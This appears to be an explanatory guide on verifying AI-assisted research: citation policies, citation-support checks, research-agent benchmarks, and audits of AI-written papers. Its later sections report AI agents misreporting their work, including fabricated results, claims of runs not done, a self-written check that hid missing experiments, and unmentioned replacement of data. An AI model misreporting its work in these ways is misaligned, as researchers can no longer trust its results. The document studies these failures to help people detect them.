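arXiv holds each author responsible for everything in a paper, including incorrect references that a model wrote. In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, said on X that authors whose work contains clear evidence of unchecked model output face a one-year ban, as Research Information reports. After the ban, they can post only papers that a peer-reviewed venue has already accepted. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, described the threshold to CERN Courier (2026) as "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", with hallucinated references as one example. Moderators verify the evidence first and authors can appeal, according to TechSpot. Integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban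 for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) support the ban but doubt that arXiv can police it at scale.

ACL, the main computational linguistics conference, rejected more than 100 papers in 2026 that it had already accepted. An automatic system flagged their references during final checks, and senior organisers confirmed that the cited works didn't exist. The authors have to resubmit through the normal process. The rule applies whether a person or a model made up the reference.

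For EMNLP 2026, the company GPTZero ran its detector on every reference in every submission, and the organisers examined whatever it flagged. A single unverifiable reference could lead to rejection and bar all of a paper's authors from the 2026 and 2027 conferences. *258篇论文因参考文献问题被拒* ("258 papers rejected over reference problems"), a post on the blog of the writing-software company Paperpal, reports that EMNLP rejected 258 submissions with 1,166 authors. EACL, the European conference in the same field, has adopted the same procedure for 2027 and may exclude authors from its 2027 and 2028 meetings.

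Machine learning conferences have been less consistent. According to the blog post *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), an independent analysis found hallucinated references in at least 53 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, and the board seemed unsure in its statement what to do about them.

Journals mostly decide case by case how to handle suspect references. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it returns papers with such references to their authors, and usually rejects a paper if they make up more than a small proportion of its references or undermine the paper as a whole. PLOS said it doesn't automatically treat a fabricated reference as misconduct, because misconduct requires intent, and that it was exploring system-wide screening. Denny and colleagues report that the Association for Computing Machinery may retract a paper over integrity problems caused by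 AI. The association's computing education journal lists fabricated references as grounds for rejection without review. Publishers rarely act after publication. When Topaz and colleagues finished their audit, publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the affected papers.

In a commentary published with the *Lancet* letter, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former editors of medical journals, argue for retracting any paper with a hallucinated reference, because authors are responsible for the whole text. David Resnik, an integrity researcher at the US National Institutes of Health, thinks it depends on whether the results rely on the citation. Topaz agrees with Resnik and notes that 91% of the affected papers had only one or two hallucinated references, though his letter includes a paper in which 18 of 30 references appear to be fabricated.

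Sakai and colleagues oppose punishing authors after a paper is accepted, partly because the fake reference may have come from Google Scholar or a reference manager. That doesn't excuse citing a work that the author can't have read, and Sakai and colleagues accept that these authors didn't consult the original. Correction still seems proportionate for a stray fake reference in the introduction, provided that someone checks the rest of the list.

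EACL's rule covers any "unverifiable" reference, which could include a real work that no database lists. An author who cites a local weather service's 1962 report, for example, would be wise to keep a scan of its title page.

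## How to check that a cited work supports the sentence

Once a researcher has confirmed that a cited work exists, the next check is *citation support*, meaning whether the work contains the claim it is cited for. This takes longer than looking up a DOI because someone has to read the work.

### How a real source can fail a sentence

The draft paragraph about hail cited Kettering and Vance (2019) for the claim that hailstones in northern Spain were larger on dusty days. Even if this invented paper existed, it could fail to support the sentence in several ways.

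| What the paper contains | Problem |
|---|---|
| Measurements of dust and rain, but not hail | Nothing on the point |
| Smaller hailstones on dusty days | The opposite result |
| Larger hailstones on dusty days in the Canary Islands | A different place or population |
| "Hailstones may be larger on dusty days", based on a difference that wasn't statistically significant | Less certainty |
| A remark in the introduction that dust enlarges hail, citing a 1998 study | No evidence of its own |

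A reader who finds the right passage will notice the first two problems immediately. The other three are easier to miss because the paper contains a sentence that seems to support the claim.

### The procedure

1. Find the passage. Search the full text, not just the abstract. If a model supplied a quotation, search for its exact words.
2. Write down what the passage asserts in one sentence, including any hedge. Do this before rereading the draft, which could influence how you read the source.
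3. Compare your sentence with the draft. Check the scope (the group, place, period and measure), the direction of the result, and the strength, such as "may" or "is associated with" instead of "causes".
4. Look through the results and limitations for anything that counts against the claim.
5. If the passage cites another work for the finding, open that work. Continue until you reach the study that collected the data or did the calculation.

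If a sentence in the draft doesn't match its source, the writer can look for the smallest change that would make it accurate, which may be as small as adding "at one site". If the corrected sentence no longer helps the argument, the cited work never supported that argument.

### Five papers and one study

Suppose that a model writes "Five studies have found that hailstones are larger on dusty days" and cites five real papers. The researcher opens each one to see what its claim is based on. (This example is also invented.)

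| Paper | Claim about dust and hail | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A, a 2006 review | Hailstones are larger on dusty days | A 1998 field study |
| B, a 2011 forecasting paper | Dust is linked to larger hail | The 1998 study |
| C, a 2015 paper on crop damage | Studies show that dust enlarges hail | A and B |
| D, a 2019 simulation | Simulated hail grows larger in dusty air | A setting chosen to match C |
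| E, a 2022 textbook chapter | The effect is well established | A, C and D |

All five lead back to the 1998 study, whose author measured hail on 38 days in one valley and found it "somewhat larger" on the dusty ones. By 2022, the finding was being called "well established", though nobody had collected new data. The model should have cited one study and mentioned the valley.

Suppose the 1998 result was three times as likely if dust enlarges hail as if it doesn't. It would then raise the researcher's confidence from 50% to 75%. Five independent results of that strength would have a combined likelihood ratio of $3^5=243$ and raise the researcher's confidence from 50% to 99.6%. But the later authors would have repeated the published 1998 result whether or not it was right. Their papers therefore have a likelihood ratio of 1, and the researcher's confidence should stay at 75%.

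Hail measurements from another valley would be independent evidence, even if the paper reporting them cited the earlier one. Recalculating the 1998 averages would check the arithmetic, but not whether those 38 days were unusual.

### How often citations fail

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 130 research questions. A program paired each sentence with its citation and fetched the cited page. A judge model then decided whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence.

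For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic. But only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of citations passed the factual check. Someone who clicks a few links and skims the pages could easily trust a report with many unsupported sentences. Newer models have since come out, so these rates may be out of date.

More searching seemed to reduce accuracy. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, accuracy fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They suggest that models with more material are more likely to mix up facts from different pages. That is plausible, but a model limited to two calls may also write simpler claims, which are easier to support. Onweller and colleagues don't report how many citations each percentage covers.

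Other tests also found low rates. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) examined answers from chatbots, and *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined reports from three open-source research agents.

| Test | What counts as a success | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Onweller and colleagues, models from the three large companies | The cited page supports the facts in the sentence | 39–77% |
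| *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* | The citation right after a claim supports it | 30–46% |
| Hirsch and colleagues | A sentence that needs a citation has one or more that support it | 7–59% |

A claim can be true even if the cited page doesn't support it. In the chatbot test, many of the other claims were supported by a different page that the answer cited, or by a search result that it didn't cite.

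### Why the rates aren't comparable

According to Rao and colleagues, citation accuracy on a test called DeepResearch Bench ranged from 78% to 94% in 2025. The figures for 2026 are lower, but the tests measure different things, so the drop doesn't mean citations have got worse.

DeepResearch Bench measures the percentage of citations that are correct (*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, 2026), so a factual sentence with no citation doesn't lower the score. But such a sentence scores zero on the recall measure in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026). DEEPRUBRIC's precision measure accepts a source that supports only "some key points" of a statement, while Onweller and colleagues fail a citation if the facts are missing from the page or the judge is uncertain.

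Rao and colleagues point out that DeepResearch Bench assumes cited pages can be retrieved, so dead links make its support rates look better than they are. Onweller and colleagues apply a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, so one citation can fail several times.

A hypothetical report illustrates how much these choices matter. It has ten factual sentences, eight of which have a citation. Four of the cited pages fully support their sentences, two support them in part, one doesn't support its sentence at all, and one link is dead.

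| Rule | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Accept partial support and ignore the dead link | 6 of 7 | 86% |
| Accept partial support and count the dead link as a failure | 6 of 8 | 75% |
| Require full support | 4 of 8 | 50% |
| Require full support and count uncited sentences as failures | 4 of 10 | 40% |

Hirsch and colleagues tested Nvidia's AI-Q on 50 questions. Its reports scored 87.6% for citation precision (whether the cited sources were relevant to the claims) and 64.5% for citation recall (whether claims that needed citations had adequate ones). A company could truthfully advertise the precision score, but a reader who wants to verify every sentence would care more about recall.

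### Tracing an unsupported sentence to its origin

Many research agents divide the work among components that each run a language model. Errors can enter at any stage, whether a searcher is finding and condensing pages, a researcher is writing notes with citations, or an orchestrator is assembling the report.

To find where, Hirsch and colleagues start with an unsupported sentence in the final report and compare it with the material that its writer received. A judge model looks for one of four errors:

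- *Hallucination*: the material doesn't fully support the sentence.
- *Uncited input reliance*: the sentence depends on notes that had no citation.
- *Uncited output*: the notes had a citation, but the writer dropped it.
- *Insufficient citations*: the writer kept only some of the citations that the sentence needs.

If the judge finds none of these, it repeats the test on the component that wrote the notes and continues until it finds an error or reaches an original page. The table gives the results for 20 questions from DeepResearch Bench.

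| System | Citation recall | Errors traced to the orchestrator | Errors that were hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% | about 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | about 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

Multiplying each system's failure rate by the share of those failures that were hallucinations gives a rough estimate of the percentage of sentences it invented. The estimates are 13% for AI-Q, 8% for MS-Agent and 88% for TrajectoryKit. So MS-Agent may have invented no more than AI-Q, even though its citation recall was half as high. Some of MS-Agent's reports cited internal notes instead of the original sources, which made the citations useless to a reader but didn't make the claims false.

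The method may overstate the orchestrator's share of the errors. It works backward from the finished report and stops at the first error it finds, so if the orchestrator drops the citation from a note that was already false, the method attributes the error to the orchestrator. The judge's labels matched those of human annotators on only 76% of 50 sentences.

Components that worked on one page at a time made errors much less often than most others, in 1% to 15% of the outputs sampled, depending on the system. AI-Q's searcher made errors in 62% of sentences when it summarised all the pages from a search together, but in 3.8% of the snippets it copied from single pages. This suggests that a researcher should ask for notes on one paper at a time, with the relevant passage attached, before asking for a synthesis.

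Hirsch and colleagues tried two similar changes in AI-Q. One gave the orchestrator snippets from the sources instead of the researcher's notes, and the other told it not to use information without a citation. Each change raised citation recall from 64.5% to about 70%. The standard errors were 3 to 4 points, so chance could explain some of the gain.

### Claim smoothing

Checking one citation at a time can miss a conclusion that is too strong for the evidence as a whole. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, call a claim *smoothed* if it draws a conclusion from several pieces of evidence and has some support, but is stronger or broader than the evidence warrants.

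One report they examined concluded that building images from discrete tokens was more promising than an approach based on Stable Diffusion. It cited a paper on Emu3, a token-based model, that contains evidence both for and against this conclusion. People in the study preferred Emu3's images to those of SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion, but a table in the same paper shows that Emu3 scored lower than SDXL on an automatic test. Someone who stopped reading at the first supporting passage would have missed the lower score.

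Singha Roy and colleagues measure smoothing in five steps, using GPT-5 mini for the first four and GPT-5 for the last:

1. Extract the report's main conclusions, keeping every hedge and condition.
2. Search each document the report cites for evidence that supports a conclusion, then search again for evidence that limits or contradicts it.
3. Identify the aspects of the conclusion that the documents discuss, such as performance or cost.
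4. File each piece of evidence under the aspect it concerns, so that the judge compares like with like.
5. Score the conclusion from 1 to 5 by the smallest change that would make it fit the evidence.

A score of 1 means that the claim needs no change, and 2 means that it needs a caveat. A score of 3 means that the general direction is right, but something important, such as the scope or certainty, has to change. A score of 4 means that the claim has to be narrowed substantially or describe the evidence as mixed, and 5 means that it has to be replaced. The judge is also instructed to count restatements of the same finding once, as in the example of the five hail papers.

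Singha Roy and colleagues tested seven systems on 125 questions from four collections. They report the results by collection, and the table combines them.

| System | Claims | Score of 3 or more | Score of 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with search | 814 | 26% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with search | 824 | 28% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with search | 839 | 50% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with search | 819 | 56% | 6% |
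| QUEST (open) | 759 | 61% | 16% |
| DR Tulu (open) | 777 | 63% | 9% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 842 | 91% | 33% |

Even the best system left out an important qualification in about a quarter of its main conclusions. Some claims combined separate findings into a result that nobody had tested. For example, one report stated that three ways of reducing the computation a model needs would work together, but the cited papers included no test of the combination. Other claims extended a result beyond the conditions of the study, or used phrases such as "definitively proves". Questions about which of two approaches was more promising, and why, seemed to encourage overstatement, perhaps because they imply that one approach is better.

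The exact percentages depend on a strict judge. Two authors scored 73 claims by hand without knowing which system had written them, and agreed on the score 58% of the time. Of the claims that GPT-5 scored 3 or more, only 62% got a 3 or more from the first annotator. That annotator's averages were also closer together, at 1.96 for Luna and 2.71 for Gemini, compared with GPT-5's 1.71 and 3.04. GPT-5 might favour other OpenAI models, but judges from Google and Anthropic ranked the three systems in this sample in the same order.

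The score is also limited because it compares a claim only with the documents the report cites. A report based entirely on one-sided sources could get a perfect score and still be wrong.

One likely cause of smoothing is that the agents hardly read their sources. On the largest collection, Luna opened 19% of the documents it cited and Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Luna worked mostly from search snippets. Their median length was 585 characters, so they would often leave out a study's limitations.

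Singha Roy and colleagues then gave the two models the full documents, instructions to match their claims to the evidence, or both. The table shows the share of claims that scored 3 or more.

| Model | Original | Instructions only | Documents only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 29% | 26% | 23% | 12% |
| Sonnet 5 | 61% | 44% | 51% | 25% |

A researcher can do the same by attaching the full papers and asking the model to state the conditions under which each result holds. At least half of the smoothed claims disappeared in this experiment, but enough remained that someone should still check the main conclusions against the papers.

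### Do agents reach the conclusions of scientific reviews?

A more demanding test is whether an agent that gathers its own evidence reaches the same conclusion as experts who spent years on the question. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* using Cochrane reviews, which assess the evidence on medical questions in detail. They turned each review's objectives into a question and used the review's conclusions as the reference answer.

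An agent with web access could find the review and copy it. Jung and colleagues therefore built a "clean room", a filter that removes Cochrane pages, other pages that reveal the review, and search results published after it. They had to update the filter when DeepSeek-V4-Pro used a memorised DOI to retrieve a review from another database.

They split each answer into single facts and compared them with the review. If the review supports a share $s$ of the facts and contradicts a share $c$, the answer's precision is

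$$P=s(1-c)$$

For example, if an answer has 40 facts, of which the review supports 16 and contradicts 4, its precision is $0.4\times0.9=0.36$. Recall is the share of the facts in the review authors' conclusions that the answer covers. The overall score, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall and ranges from 0 to 1.

OpenAI's o3-deep-research, the best of eight systems tested on 268 reviews, scored 0.508 with open web access and 0.337 in the clean room. All eight scored lower in the clean room, so some of their apparent skill came from finding the answer online. In a September 2026 update with 185 newer reviews, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411, while six other recent models scored between 0.299 and 0.324. Jung and colleagues also submitted 100 of the original Cochrane conclusions as answers, and these scored 0.95. This shows that the scoring works, but not how well a second team of experts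 would do.

The judge compared answers with the review's abstract and plain-language summary, so it counted a true detail that appeared in neither as unsupported. An F1 of 0.411 doesn't mean that 41% of the conclusions were right. Between 45% and 84% of the original systems' answers contained at least one fact that contradicted the review, but long answers had more chances to include one. GPT-5.1, for example, wrote about 53 facts per answer. If each had an independent 2% chance of contradicting the review, 66% of answers would contain at least one contradiction.

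The kinds of error are more worrying than the scores. Some agents reversed the effect of a treatment or overstated "very uncertain" evidence, and some reported effect sizes that appeared in none of the sources they had found. Jung and colleagues read 20 logs and found errors in synthesis in 18 and errors in finding or choosing sources in 6. No filter kept OpenEvidence, a search tool for clinicians, from using the review, but 51% of its answers still contradicted the review at least once. A researcher who finds a recent systematic review on the question should read its conclusions instead of relying on a model's summary.

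### Hosseini's criticism of counting fake references

Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that the *Lancet* audit of fabricated references was "simplistic" and "low-hanging fruit". He sees a bigger problem in citations that AI has not wholly invented but that are inaccurate, biased or incomplete, and said we are "far from being able to even detect them". He also objected that Topaz and colleagues didn't separate references that a paper's conclusions depend on from less important ones.

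Hosseini is probably right that citations that don't support their sentences are a bigger problem than citations of nonexistent works. Nonexistent works make up at most a few percent of references in published papers, whereas in most of the tests above, a quarter or more of citations did not support their sentences. But those tests used unedited model output, and authors may correct some of the errors before publication. His remark about detection now looks slightly too pessimistic, since automatic judges can find many unsupported claims, though not reliably enough to accuse an author.

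Topaz told Retraction Watch that fabricated references already in the literature won't disappear when models improve. The fabrication rate was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers, which matters because researchers rely on reviews for an overview.

Defenders of the counts could add that a program can check whether millions of cited works exist, because that question usually has a clear answer. Whether a work supports a sentence is harder to judge. The two medical doctors who labelled facts for Jung and colleagues agreed only 69% of the time on whether a review supported, contradicted or did not support a fact. A fabricated reference also gives an editor a reason to check whether the paper's other citations support their sentences.

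Long before language models existed, authors cited real papers for claims those papers didn't support, as a commenter on the Retraction Watch article pointed out. To show how much AI has added to this problem, someone would need to measure how often citations support the claims they're attached to in papers from before and after ChatGPT, using the same definition of support and the same judges.

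## How to check computed results and proofs

The other factual claims on the researcher's list come from data or from a calculation, so no published source can settle them. For a number that a program produced, the checks go in this order:

1. Collect the program, the data it read and its logs (the record it writes while running). If a chatbot did the analysis, ask for the exact code it ran.
2. Read the code beside the description of the method, especially the lines that load the data and the lines that compute the number.
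3. Run the program again on the original data, in an empty folder so that it can't reuse saved results.
4. Compare the output with the sentence. The output has to give the same quantity for the same group and run, as well as the same digits.
5. Find out how many other analyses the model tried, then work out how often chance alone would produce a result this strong.

The first four steps take a few minutes for the two hail averages. The code might show, for example, that the model dropped 12 days with no dust reading, and the draft should mention the omission.

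The second step matters because a rerun can reproduce a meaningless number. One conference paper reported that its method succeeded in 85.5% of trials, but its code generated that figure by adding random noise to a fixed success rate of 0.85, without counting any trials. Running the code again would give nearly the same figure.

### Papers that don't match their code

That example comes from *FABSCORE*, by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, a paper at the 2026 ICML conference on machine learning. They automated most of the procedure above for AI-written papers. A coding agent lists every number in a paper's tables and results section, along with its figures. It then looks for contradictions between the paper, the code and the logs, and runs the experiments if reading alone doesn't settle a claim. Each claim gets one of six verdicts:

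- *Verified*: the code or its output supports the claim.
- *Data fabrication*: the code uses different data from the data in the paper.
- *Experiment fabrication*: the code follows a different procedure.
- *Result fabrication*: the code produces a different number.
- *No code files*: nothing in the folder could have produced the result.
- *Insufficient evidence*: some relevant code exists, but not enough to decide.

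"Fabrication" is broader here than in ordinary use, because it doesn't require intent. A wrongly coded formula counts.

Chen and colleagues applied the method to 144 papers. Some came from Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with an AI as the main author, and the rest came from three automated systems.

| Source | Claims | Verified | Uncheckable | Fabricated | Papers with a fabrication |
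|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist (2024) | 1,271 | 82.5% | 3.6% | 13.9% | 43.3% |
| MLR-Agent (2025) | 530 | 41.7% | 7.4% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 2,438 | 19.8% | 68.5% | 11.7% | 59.3% |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 1,387 | 30.0% | 16.5% | 53.6% | 81.5% |
| FARS (2026) | 1,352 | 97.9% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 10.0% |
| All | 6,978 | 50.0% | 28.8% | 21.2% | 47.9% |

The agent found only 11.7% of all claims in the accepted conference papers to be fabricated, but it could check less than a third of them. Among the claims it could check, 37% were fabricated, compared with 64% in the rejected papers.

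Four in five fabrications concerned the experiment. The most common cause was a fixed or simulated value in place of a claimed measurement, followed by a formula that gave wrong values. Chen and colleagues suspect that the systems proposed methods that were too complicated for them to build, then took shortcuts. Even FARS, the newest system and by far the cleanest, had a paper that reported an effect of about 10 percentage points when the figure in its results file was 2.2.

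Researchers confirmed 142 of the 144 fabrications (98.6%) that the agent, Claude Code, flagged in a sample of 30 papers, so a flag is strong evidence of a real mismatch. But the researchers didn't look for fabrications that the agent had missed. OpenAI's Codex flagged 337 claims in the same 30 papers, and the researchers confirmed 270. If the two agents counted claims in the same way, Claude Code found at most 53% of the fabrications (142 of 270). The true rate of fabrication is therefore probably well above 21.2%.

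Reading the paper alone catches far fewer fabricated claims. The AI reviewers at Agents4Science raised concerns about only 142 of the 1,027 in the conference papers. They usually caught these by noticing a contradiction within the text, and very rarely by comparing the text with the code.

### Which run produced the number

Newer agents rarely invent results outright, but they often misdescribe what they did. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had nine agents write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, each in a direction that an original author had proposed. A judge model then checked each follow-up against a list of conditions for honest reporting and passed it only if it met all of them. Of the 135 follow-ups, 114 failed. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. The other six agents failed on every follow-up.

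Only two papers presented hard-coded values as results, but 90 didn't match their code, and 68 claimed work that the agent hadn't done. Alfaqeeh and colleagues reanalysed the verdicts and give typical cases. One paper claimed 400 rounds of training where the logs show 320, and another claimed ten repeats where the agent had run nine. The strict rule explains part of the failure rate, but not most of it. If 90% of the conditions had been enough, 31 papers would have passed instead of 21, all from the same three agents.

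GPT-6 Astra ranked first, but it was also the judge, which makes the result look suspicious. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers, and it also rated those by OpenAI's agents the cleanest. But it passed 12 of the 30, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6, so the pass rate depends heavily on the judge.

An agent's report that everything ran is weak evidence. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs and found that the agent had accepted its own work too readily in 58 of them. In one, Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of its schedule. It then wrote a program that checked for missing runs against the schedule instead of the plan, and the program reported 41 of 41 complete. A researcher should compare the results with the original plan.

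Numbers from the wrong run are harder to spot, because a search of the files will find them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a paper that gave 0.9992 as the score of its new method, but the only matching entry belonged to the method it was supposed to beat. Another paper reported an "overhead multiplier" of 1.57, but the only match in the files was a step that took 1.57 seconds. Other papers reported a standard deviation as a mean, or a single run as the average of several.

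Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program to catch such errors. For each number in a paper, it finds the entries in the agent's result files with the same value and scores how many words their labels share with the surrounding text. It then repeats the search with up to ten slightly different numbers, called decoys. The program certifies the number only if its score is high enough and exceeds every decoy's.

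They tested it on 211 numbers that people had already tried to trace by hand. Of the 85 numbers it certified, 78 came from the right result. It failed to certify 87% of the numbers people couldn't trace, but also 51% of those they could. A failure to certify is therefore weak evidence that a number is wrong, and a person needs to check it.

Claude Opus 5.5, a language model given the best-matching entries, recognised more of the traceable numbers than the program did (95%), but it also accepted more of the untraceable ones (36%, compared with 13%). Of the numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues had kept out of the tuning, 52 were accepted by both methods, and 51 of those acceptances were right. It makes sense to run the program first, then use the model to decide the order in which a person should check the remaining numbers.

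### Choices that the paper leaves out

A paper can match its code exactly and still mislead if the AI system that wrote it ran many experiments and reported only the best. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) of Carnegie Mellon University tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for this and three other pitfalls. Both systems carry out a machine-learning project and write the paper.

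To rule out memorised answers, the researchers invented a task in which a program has to learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting strings of coloured shapes. They then designed a separate test for each pitfall.

| Pitfall | Test | Agent Laboratory | The AI Scientist v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy datasets | Choose 4 of 20 datasets, seeing only the best previous score on each | Chose the first four listed in 82% of runs | Made 47% of its choices from the easiest fifth |
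| Using test data in training | Make 20% or 30% of the test answers wrong, so that a much higher score than 80% or 70% is suspicious | No sign of it | No sign of it |
| Choosing a flattering measure | Offer two equally good measures, one of which looks worse on the test data | Followed the order in the instructions | Often used neither |
| Reporting the best test result | Reverse the test scores of five finished experiments | Chose the experiment with the worst training and validation results 10% of the time, up from 1% | Chose it 49% of the time, up from 0% |

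The AI Scientist v2 seems to have favored easy datasets because of the scores in its instructions. When Luo and colleagues removed the scores, the share of its choices that came from the easiest fifth of datasets fell to 18%, about what random choice would give.

In the leakage test, The AI Scientist v2 reported accuracies between 97% and 100% in four runs, which should have been impossible. It had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it made up, rather than training on the test data. Its papers didn't always mention the replacement.

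Choosing a method by its test score tends to overstate its accuracy, because the best of many scores is partly luck. Suppose a system tries ten methods, each with a true accuracy of 70%, on 1,000 test questions. Each measured score typically varies by about 1.4 percentage points through chance. If the errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 72.2% on average, and a paper that mentions only this method will report an improvement that doesn't exist.

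Luo and colleagues then tested whether a reviewer could detect the pitfalls. For each pitfall, they assembled 200 projects, half with it and half without, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash classify them. They had planted some of the errors themselves because the systems didn't produce enough.

| What the model saw | Pitfalls detected | False alarms | Accuracy | Likelihood ratio of a detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
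| The paper | 47.0% | 44.3% | 51.4% | 1.1 |
| The paper, logs and code | 78.3% | 30.0% | 74.0% | 2.6 |

Given only the paper, Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better than guessing. Its warnings were more informative when it also had the logs and code, but they were still weak evidence. If 10% of projects had a given pitfall, a warning would raise the chance that a project had it to about 22%. The model is old and fairly small, so a current one would probably do better with the same files. No model can find an abandoned experiment from a paper that doesn't mention it.

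*Science* covered this study on 6 May 2026, when Shah presented it at a research-integrity conference in Vancouver. The story's opening, which Library Learning Space (2026) reposted, names the same two systems and describes the results as already in a preprint. The story's summary, that the systems made up data and reported only their best outcomes, matches the paper. NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* goes further and suggests that the agents may not be honest. The paper doesn't support that suggestion, because Luo and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate metric misuse, and selecting the first four datasets on a list is at worst careless.

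### Whether chance would do as well

Correct code can also produce a result that is no better than chance. A *null model* simulates the results that chance alone would give. *When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025) used null models to audit three radiation biology hypotheses from Kosmos, the research agent whose interpretations failed more often than its data results.

They rebuilt each analysis on the public dataset Kosmos had used. They then replaced Kosmos's genes with random ones thousands of times and counted how often the random genes did at least as well. The table gives this share as *p*.

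| What Kosmos proposed | Data | Result | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A score from five DNA-repair genes predicts how strongly cells activate p53, a protein that responds to DNA damage | 4 cell lines | Correlation of −0.40 | 0.756 |
| The gene OGT predicts how far radiation turns down one group of genes | 16 breast cancer cell lines | Correlation of 0.23 | 0.341 |
| The gene CDO1 predicts how far radiation turns up another group | The same 16 lines | Correlation of 0.70 | 0.0039 |
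| A 12-gene score predicts which prostate cancers return after treatment | 248 patients | Concordance index of 0.613 | 0.0166 |
| The same 12-gene score | The same patients | Hazard ratio of 2.46 | 0.3738 |

Nusrat and Nusrat judged the DNA-repair hypothesis false, the CDO1 finding well supported, and the 12-gene score plausible but uncertain.

Four cell lines are too few to settle the DNA-repair question. The test compares how the lines rank on the two measures, using Spearman's formula

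$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d$ is the difference between a line's two ranks and $n$ is the number of lines. Four lines can fall in only 24 orders, and 18 of these give a correlation of at least 0.40 in one direction or the other. That is 75%, almost exactly what 10,000 random gene sets gave. Even a perfect correlation, positive or negative, would turn up by chance in 2 of the 24 orders, or 8.3% of the time, which misses the usual 5% threshold. By this standard, the dataset couldn't have supported the hypothesis whatever it contained. "Untested" would be a fairer verdict than "false".

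The CDO1 result depends on how Kosmos chose the gene. If it named CDO1 from the literature before looking at the data, *p* = 0.0039 is impressive. But if it searched about 20,000 genes for strong correlations, then about

$$20{,}000\times0.0039=78$$

genes in the same data would do as well, and a search was bound to find one of them. The random genes in the audit went through no such search, so the comparison isn't fair to them.

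Nusrat and Nusrat don't say how many genes Kosmos screened. They write that it examined correlations and also drew on literature about metabolism and stress, so it probably didn't choose CDO1 from correlations alone. They have published Kosmos's prompts and reports, where a reader can look for the number. Until someone establishes it, CDO1 is only a good candidate for a new experiment.

The audit also ran five tests, which raises the chance of a false positive. If all five null hypotheses were true and the tests were independent, at least one *p* would fall below 0.05 about 23% of the time. The Bonferroni correction multiplies each *p* by the number of tests. CDO1 then has a *p* of about 0.02 and still passes, while the better result for the 12-gene score rises to 0.083 and fails. This correction covers only the audit's own tests, not any earlier search by Kosmos.

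Reusing the dataset limits all of these results, as Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge. If the 16 cell lines are unusual, a second analysis of them will be wrong in the same way. The genes that radiation turned up were also especially common in one subtype of breast cancer, so CDO1 might be more active in that subtype without affecting the response to radiation. Measurements from other cell lines would test whether the correlation holds, and switching CDO1 off would test whether it is the cause.

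The 12-gene score did well on one measure and poorly on the other, partly because they measure different things. The concordance index is the share of patient pairs in which the score correctly predicts whose cancer returns first, so guessing would give 0.5. The hazard ratio is how much the risk multiplies when the score rises by one unit, so it depends on the size of the unit. Halving every patient's score would square the hazard ratio without improving the predictions. Nusrat and Nusrat don't mention putting the random scores on a common scale, so the concordance index is probably the fairer comparison. By that measure, the score is still uncertain after the correction for five tests, as they classified it.

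An ordinary significance test gave a more encouraging result for the 12-gene score (*p* = 0.007), because it measures only whether the score is related to the cancer's return. Many random sets of genes are also related to it, probably because they reflect how fast a tumour's cells divide. To claim that these 12 genes are special, a researcher has to show that they are more strongly related to the cancer's return than random sets are.

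The hail researcher can build a null model by shuffling the dust readings among the 180 days and recalculating the gap between the two averages. If a gap of at least 7 mm appears in 40 of 10,000 shuffles, *p* is 0.004. If the AI tried 12 cutoffs for a "dusty" day and kept the one with the biggest gap, the same search has to be repeated on each shuffle. A gap of at least 7 mm might then appear in 300 shuffles, which raises *p* to 0.03. Shuffling only within each month would also be wise, since dust and large hail may both be more common in summer.

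### What a proof checker guarantees

A correct proof remains correct however many other problems an AI model failed to solve, whereas a statistical result is weaker evidence when many other tests failed. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 mathematical problems. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026). If these had been 4,000 statistical tests, about 200 would have passed the 5% threshold by luck.

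OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported. Such an error is easy to overlook in a long proof.

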